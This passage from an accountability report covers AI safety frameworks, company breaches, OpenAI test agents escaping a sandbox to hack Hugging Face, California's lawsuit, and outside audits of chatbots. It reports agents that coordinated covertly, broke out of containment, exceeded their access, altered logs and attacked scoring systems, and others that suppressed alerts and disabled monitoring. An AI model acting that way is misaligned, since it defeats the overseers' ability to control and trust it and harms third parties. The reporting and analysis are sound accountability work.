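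OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of these models' system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law with each release. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

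How serious the omission is depends on the risk. For cyberattacks, readers can work out the tier because the definition of tier 3 matches that of "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates Astra as Critical. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has not defined separate tiers, so it had none to assign.

The main gap is in loss of control. The new framework has three tiers for it, but the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so readers have no other rating to convert. A tier 2 model, for instance, can do sustained expert work and reliably evade detection, even by people monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on alignment and on whether monitoring works, including tests of whether the model can evade a monitor. But OpenAI did not give readers its conclusion about which tier those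 results put the model in.

OpenAI has a partial defense. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and it promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", without saying that those details will include the tier. It may also have assigned tiers privately. But the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires seems incomplete without the overall rating. The Midas Project has shown that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but a court would have to decide whether their absence is illegal.

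### Grok Code Fast 1: a number over the limit

Most promises in these frameworks contain no number that a reader could check, but one of xAI's did. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%.

AI Lab Watch noticed, and its head, Zach Stein-Perlman, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

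It is a weak excuse to say that a coding model may have fewer conversations in which lying matters. xAI adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only chats. If xAI wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into its framework the week before. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher puts just inside the limit at 49%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the rule eventually worked or xAI trained the model until it passed this particular test.

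xAI had supplied both the limit and the result, so the checker needed no inside information. SB 53 was not yet in force, however, and the company faced no penalty under it.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think: tests of an earlier model

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

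The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also carried out "additional safety evaluations", which had shown that the launch was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it (Google's term for a system card). The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public could use the model for a week before seeing any evaluation of it.

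This allegation is harder to prove than the one against xAI. The jump in the score looks dramatic, but modes like Deep Think spend longer on each problem, which can raise a score without any change to the underlying model. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison. The timing of the next release is suggestive, but doesn't prove which model Google was using.

The promise that Gallagher quotes is also a promise to evaluate, and Google says it did evaluate. Google's second answer makes its first look incomplete, but both can be true. To show a breach, someone would have to see the additional evaluations or establish that Google never ran them. In this case the watchdog learned more by questioning Google than by reading its documents, which alone would not have revealed that Google claimed to have unpublished tests.

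### When companies change the rules

Anthropic's case differs because the Midas Project does not accuse the company of breaking a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. Gallagher, a critic, calls the policy the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but just before the Act took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. The framework defines tiers of risk but, according to Gallagher, does not bind the company to any particular safeguard at each tier. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older policy because they found it more comprehensive. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of that policy, without the commitment to pause.

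Gallagher reports the company's reasons second-hand. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky also said he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

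Karnofsky's argument that testers may report dangerous results more honestly if those results no longer force a company to stop deserves to be taken seriously. Gujarat's factory auditors had a similar incentive to underreport, and most of the soot readings they reported were just under the legal limit. But the same could be said of any rule with consequences. The researchers in Gujarat kept the limit and gave the auditors a reason to measure honestly. Similarly, Anthropic could have asked outsiders to decide whether its models had reached the threshold.

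Kaplan's reason implies that pledges will weaken across the industry, and they have. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

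These changes make breaches harder to find. Suppose a company's model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready, and the company carries on. That would breach the old promise, but it is no longer a breach once the company has deleted the promise. A watchdog that counted only breaches would record an improvement. A checker therefore has to compare the framework with its earlier versions as well as with the model.

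Stelling and colleagues compared versions and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the limits. xAI may have had good reasons for dropping them, but readers can't tell without a record of what changed and why.

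A similar difficulty arises because OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has one document for the law and another for its wider practices. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a table in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI no longer designates as its framework under SB 53. If the same dispute arose over a new model, OpenAI could argue that the Act does not require it to follow that table, although the Act's ban on misleading statements would still apply.

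Gallagher doubts that independent audits would solve this, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a compliance framework it wrote to be easy to pass. Gallagher's model is US financial accounting, where a nonprofit board supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards, and companies can't write the rules their auditors apply. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of prescribed standards on much the same grounds as Bailey, that the technology is changing too fast. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but thinks the record since 2025 shows that companies shouldn't either.

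### What documents can and cannot prove

A reader of a company's documents can prove that a promised report is missing or that the company's figures exceed its own limit, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company tested its model well.

OpenAI published a lot about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, including unfavorable results. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. They submitted 21 methods, six of which worked on all six test requests. In about ten hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a method that succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable because such methods are hard to discover and its other monitoring could still catch the people who used them.

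A reader of these results may well doubt that the safeguards were "robust and effective", but OpenAI, unlike xAI with Grok, set no acceptable failure rate to compare the results with.

The results also depend on who did the testing. OpenAI observed that its more skilled groups of testers took less time to find methods that worked on every request, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. A company that used only weak testers could therefore publish a reassuring result without saying anything false. The number of hours would look impressive, and readers would not be able to tell how good the testers were.

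Readers also cannot tell how many breaches they have missed. The Midas Project investigates releases that look suspicious, so its cases cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project both identified the problem with Grok Code Fast 1, but the second finding may not have been an independent back-check, because AI Lab Watch had already publicised the problem. Even two groups working separately would both miss a skipped test that the company falsely reported as done.

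Wang and colleagues suggest that each commitment specify in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and that companies report, perhaps six months later, on what they did. Some companies' silence would then clearly break a promise to publish, but these changes would not show whether the reports were true.

Document checks can also miss good conduct. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and permissions (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is evidence against Gallagher's claim that companies drop their commitments whenever they conflict with a release. Companies publish system cards mainly for models they release, so somebody who read every card would see the cases where a safety rule failed to stop a release but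 few where it stopped one. OpenAI chose to announce this cancellation, but other companies may have withheld models without telling anyone.

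## The Hugging Face incident and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was probably the worst loss of control that an AI company has disclosed. It mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and no outsider could see the test.

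### From the first warning to the attack

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on isolation to keep the test safe, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to those 198. Agents with a lot of computing time rarely gave up on them and instead tried increasingly risky methods.

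The dates below come from that account, from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and from Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of how OpenAI has restructured.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
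| Late June | Gained administrator access to an internal service | Responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the service | OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Regained contact with each other and the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion, disclosed it |
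| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI security alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly |

About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied several of its private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data.

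OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models had been looking for the test's answers. A month later, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published an analysis that corrected this account. The models already had a way to produce the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They also put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their actions. OpenAI found that its version of the scoring system did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have raised the models' scores.

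Investigators who rely on logs will have to allow for such tampering, as India's social auditors do with muster rolls.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. But as Forlini reported, it limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May and June or the days afterwards when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. The independent report is therefore much better evidence about the agents' behavior than about the company's behavior. OpenAI covered the longer period in its own report, though it did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

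### Who noticed first

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta attributes this account to OpenAI.

OpenAI has published a different account. On 21 July it wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity "internally". In August it added that its monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and that staff had connected this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI may have told Bonta's office something it did not publish, or Bonta may have simplified what OpenAI said.

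The two sides disagree about what led OpenAI to the discovery, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's alert came six days after the main attack and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. Even if the alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, the staff who investigated it could connect it to a publicly reported attack.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to notice the incident and report it, because it had its own security team and logs and could publish its findings without anyone's permission. Other victims may have depended more on OpenAI to tell them. In late July, OpenAI said it was still finding a small number of accounts on other services that its models had used, and was notifying the services' owners.

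### What OpenAI had promised about monitoring and containment

According to California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and that it broke its internal policies.

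OpenAI has admitted some of the facts behind the first allegation. It had invested heavily in monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A general statement that OpenAI monitors its models could therefore have been true of most of its work but not of a test in which it had removed other safeguards. An outsider would have had to ask which activities OpenAI did not monitor.

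OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect a different kind of escape.

The dispute over containment is more evenly balanced. In an August letter to OpenAI, fifteen states led by Iowa alleged that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI replies in its August account that it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

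This defence is reasonable for May but much weaker for July, because by then agents had already reached the internet and some OpenAI staff had seen it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. If so, they acted in good faith, but the company had failed to pass a serious warning on to them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

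### The safety terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

California already had unusual leverage over OpenAI. In October 2025, the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in exchange for 20 commitments.

One of these requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Another lets a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the Attorney General's office, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

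In September 2026 Not For Private Gain tried to check the commitments one by one from public information. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumed that it was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially broken, including the rule about considering only the mission, and found the remaining four unclear or only partly kept. The group had called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so it was not inclined to be generous, but it relied on so many presumptions more because of secrecy than bias. For instance, outsiders don't know how often OpenAI meets the Attorney General's office or what they discuss.

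The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But all its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it has any staff of its own. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. OpenAI had the same committee oversee its review of the Hugging Face incident, which was awkward because a thorough review would have to cover how well the committee itself had supervised the company.

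### The investigation and the complaint

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). About seven weeks later, California sued both the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta relies on two general laws. California's unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices, such as false assurances about safety. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the community at large, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices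 and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking civil penalties.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges further attacks, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

In the figure of 80, an agent that opened a forbidden web page and a swarm that broke into a company might each count as one loss of control. Readers also can't convert the figure into a rate without the number of tests. OpenAI wrote in July that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, which could still be true if most of the 80 were minor. A developer that had never looked could truthfully report no known incidents, so some of the total may reflect a more thorough search after July. Similarly, the Indian states with working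 audit units report the most fraud.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state learned little more from OpenAI than a member of the public could have, despite its subpoena powers.

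OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to Not For Private Gain, people had left the test environment open by mistake in those cases, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs and coordinated on a much larger scale. The comparison helps OpenAI a little, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company misled people about its own safeguards.

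Pusateri has a better point about transparency. Bonta used several of OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less. But if publishing a failure protected a company from being sued over it, a developer could neglect its safeguards and then avoid a lawsuit by disclosing the failure.

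No court has yet tested the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, six days after filing the suit, and wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

### Why the suit does not lead with SB 53

Bonta's complaint does not cite SB 53 in its caption or introduction. The Act could still come up in the case, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on a violation of another law.

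Bonta has not publicly explained this choice, but the Act's limits suggest some likely reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack fell outside the Act's reporting duty and that the Act expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The state could instead have accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. But the framework that counts under the Act is the Frontier Governance Framework, which, unlike the older Preparedness Framework, largely concerns models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. The unfair competition law avoids this problem because it can apply to a misleading statement wherever the company made it.

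Some critics blame Governor Newsom's veto of an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who helped write the Not For Private Gain report, told Mission Local that the bill could have started a move towards mandatory audits. An annual auditor would probably not have been present on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests, but one who had asked beforehand for a list of unmonitored tests might have found the gap.

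OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, then proposed a year later to extend it by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that smaller competitors would find such rules harder to afford, but he thought the rules might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

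### What a maximum fine would cost OpenAI

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue of well over $10 billion.

To apply the deterrence formula, suppose that outsiders would detect half of all breaches like this one, and the state would then fine the company in a tenth of those cases:

0.5 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

Even if detection and punishment were certain, the expected penalty would be only $1 million. OpenAI has not said what it would have cost to monitor the July tests properly, but it described its new security measures as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests they cost much more than $1 million. A company that cared only about money would skip such measures and risk the fine.

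The state could seek a larger penalty by proving more violations. It could not simply count each of the 80 alleged losses of control as a violation, because losing control of an agent in a test does not by itself break the Act. Even if it could, and a court imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $80 million, less than three days of OpenAI's revenue.

Making a company give up its profits, as Bonta demands, is a better deterrent in one way, because the sanction grows with the company's gain. But it does not deter fully on its own. A company that makes $50 million by skimping on safety, with a 40% chance of having to give the money back, still expects to keep $30 million on average. A court would therefore have to add penalties or order changes that the company would rather avoid. It would also have difficulty working out how much OpenAI had profited from badly supervised tests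 of a model it never sold.

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, which only California's Attorney General can seek. The Midas Project has filed complaints, the first of which Nolan reported in February, but no fine is known to have followed. SB 53 is less than a year old, and cases take time. Still, Andhra Pradesh recovered about an eighth of the money its auditors reported stolen, which is a low share but more than California is known to have collected under SB 53.

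The incident has already hurt OpenAI much more than a fine would. The company paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It did all this after Hugging Face made the attack public and before the state sued. OpenAI might have done the same if it had discovered the breach privately, since its own systems had been compromised too, but outsiders could not have known whether it did.

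## Testing released AI products from outside

Outsiders could not watch OpenAI's internal tests, but anyone with an account can try a released product. If a company promises that its chatbot will no longer do something, a tester can ask for that thing many times and count how often the chatbot does it. Of all the checks on AI companies, this is the most similar to a social audit in which villagers compare a muster roll with the days they worked.

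### The Grok retest

In January 2026 the social media company X announced limits on image generation by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had been making sexualised images of women, and some children, without their consent, in such numbers that governments around the world objected. X said it would block Grok from producing these images in public posts. It also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming the places.

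Nine reporters then tested Grok, as described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, who were in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person had not agreed. They did this in two rounds, in mid-January and late January. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts:

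| Round | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Unclear requests can't explain most of these failures. In 31 of the first 45, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade someone.

The failure rates may make Grok's safeguards look more effective than they were, because some of the apparent refusals may have been malfunctions. Of the 24 requests that didn't produce the image, Grok described only seven as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, which suggests that xAI could have built a working safeguard.

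Whether X broke its promise is less clear. The announcement covered public posts, and the reporters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. The failures came from the chatbot, which the first part of the promise did not mention. The second part might have applied in Britain, where people who create such images can face prosecution, but X had never said which countries it meant. Before the test showed how little the restrictions covered, officials had treated the announcement as a solution. The British regulator Ofcom called it welcome, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok.

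xAI repeatedly answered questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company would say whether it had changed anything between the rounds. Reuters could not tell if the lower second rate reflected a new model, a new policy or chance. If Grok's true failure rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 10–15% of the time. So Grok may have improved, but the numbers don't establish it, and a safeguard that fails two times in three is hardly working anyway.

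In June a *Wired* investigation still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the images may have been old, in which case xAI had failed to remove them rather than to block them. On 23 November two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies, alleging that they avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)) and built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)).

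Reuters was not solely responsible for this. Before the second round, thirty-five attorneys general had written to xAI, and California's had ordered it to stop on 16 January. Few outside tests lead to anything comparable. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with work by journalists, campaigners and others, and found that audits seldom changed what companies or governments did. The money at stake over Grok is also much larger than SB 53's maximum fine. Clubic reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares.

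### How many refusals are enough?

Grok failed so often that three or four requests would probably have exposed it. Rare failures take much more work to find. If a product fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that a tester sees at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that a product with failure rate p passes all n requests. If a product fails once in 100 requests on average, a tester who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one failure and a 37% chance of seeing none.

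| True failure rate | 55 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 42% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

A tester who has seen no failures has the opposite problem, because she doesn't know *p* and wants to know how high it could still be. The usual answer is the failure rate that would give a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

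95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

No number of refusals can prove that a product never fails. If a rival chatbot had refused all 55 of the reporters' first-round requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 55, or about 5.5%. After 300 refusals in a row, the bound would be 1%. Even at that rate, a million such requests a month would produce 10,000 images.

Both formulas assume independent trials, which real tests rarely have. A reporter who gets one picture out of a chatbot will often ask for a worse one in the same conversation. If 55 requests were variations on ten ideas, and the chatbot treated every version of an idea alike, the test would effectively have ten trials and the bound would be around 26% (3 ÷ *n* is a little too high when *n* is this small). The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. A chatbot that refuses 300 blunt requests may still comply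 when a user is more persistent.

### Simulated teenagers and ChatGPT

Promises to protect children are harder to test, since nobody wants to use real children to look for failures. Kaun (2026) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, used imaginary children in its 2025 study, *Fake Friend*. Researchers set up ChatGPT accounts for three 13-year-olds. One was depressed, another wanted to lose weight and the third was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers then held two hours of conversation based on a list of 20 questions.

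ChatGPT gave the depressed teenager advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote a suicide plan after 65 minutes. PBS reported that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings first and then detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI said it was still working on the problem.

The overall failure rate CCDH found is less certain. Its researchers repeated their questions on a larger scale and, according to the Associated Press, classed more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous. Kaun gives the rate as 43%, but a later CCDH test of the same model also produced that figure, so the two studies may have been mixed up.

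The later test is more useful here because it followed a safety promise. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to safety, "safe completions". It had trained earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, which worked badly when a request could be innocent or dangerous. CCDH tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o with 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52, according to Futurism. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said OpenAI had promised greater safety but delivered an upgrade with more potential for harm.

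The numbers don't quite support that. If the two models were equally risky, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly 15–20% of the time. But the numbers do make it very unlikely that GPT-5 was much safer on these prompts, which is still a concern because OpenAI had presented the model as an improvement.

OpenAI objected that CCDH had missed changes it made in early October, including an updated model and parental controls. That limits what the test shows about ChatGPT after October, but the test was still a fair check of OpenAI's August claim. OpenAI's other objection is stronger. CCDH had used the API, the connection other companies' software uses to reach a model, whereas teenagers use the ChatGPT app, which OpenAI said had extra protections.

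Testers and companies have had this argument before. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition software on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default. The paper says audits should examine products as people actually use them. By that standard, the ACLU had a stronger case than Amazon, and OpenAI has a stronger case than the testers in the current dispute.

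Any test with invented users also has limits. CCDH chose dangerous topics, wrote the characters and judged the answers itself, so a 43% failure rate on its questions doesn't mean that 43% of teenagers' conversations go wrong. Gizmodo found a later CCDH study, *Killer Apps*, alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. In that study, CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). Eight chatbots helped in more than half of the tests. Perplexity and Meta AI helped nearly every time, and only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the user.

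### Which model is answering?

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), a team at McGill University in Montreal, tested both routes into the same products. They had an AI model hold 420 conversations with four chatbots, in English and French, and push each one to produce harmful material of kinds named in a Canadian online safety bill. A judge model from a company outside the test scored the answers. In 145 conversations, about a third, the chatbot supplied the material in full.

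Gemini failed in 62% of conversations through the API and 67% through the public app, so the app seems to have added no protection. Claude failed in one of 60 conversations through its API, or about 2%, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Meta AI, which the team could test only as an app, failed in 5%.

That last result is hard to reconcile with CCDH's, in which Meta AI was among the worst. The two groups asked for different things and counted failures differently, and Meta may have added its filter after CCDH finished. A parent who read only one of the studies would have had the wrong idea of what the other found.

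ChatGPT failed in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% through the app, which is consistent with OpenAI's objection. But the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the team tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so the team can't say whether the app's extra protections or the different models explain the gap.

They also reached the APIs through a broker, which may pass requests to other hosts, so a tester may not know which model she is testing. She can't find out by asking the chatbot. Comparing two answers doesn't work either, because a language model's output is partly random and the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

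*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. The tester needs a reference, a source she trusts to be the named model. She sends the same prompts many times to the reference and to the service, then calculates how different the two sets of answers are. One standard way to check whether the difference is more than chance is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again, thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, she concludes that the service is not supplying the same model in the same form. A dataset published with the paper contains a million answers from five models for testing such methods, including answers from compressed versions, which are cheaper to run.

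*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It covered three resellers, eight combinations of model and reseller, and four sets of questions. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from OpenAI's own versions on mathematics and science questions.

A test with a 5% threshold wrongly flags an honest seller one time in 20. If the researchers ran all 32 possible comparisons, every seller was honest, and the tests were independent, the formula for rare failures gives a chance of 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%, that at least one test would wrongly flag a seller. A single failed test would therefore be weak evidence. The evidence against this reseller is stronger because both models failed on both subjects and a separate identification method supported the result.

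Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify that the service is honest, because the two models might differ on questions the test didn't include. A failure also doesn't show what the seller supplied instead, or whether it was less safe.

Outsiders also need that trusted reference. If a developer has released a model's weights, testers can run their own copy. For a closed model, the best reference is the developer's own service, so testers can catch a dishonest reseller but can't confirm that the developer is supplying the model it describes in its system card. They can still detect that something has changed, for example by comparing a large set of answers saved in January with a new set collected in March.

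Companies change models, filters and hidden instructions without announcing it, so a repeat test may measure a different product. Suppose a chatbot fails 80% of requests until an unannounced update halfway through a test, and none afterwards. The tester will report a failure rate of 40%, which is wrong for both versions. A company can also fix only its answers to the prompts that a newspaper has published. Dated records help with the first problem, and new prompts of the same difficulty help with the second.

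### Teachers and queer communities as auditors

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can calculate a failure rate. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and found only 45 that help auditors discover harms. People who know a subject from their own lives can help find them. Vecchione and colleagues trace this kind of testing to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination.

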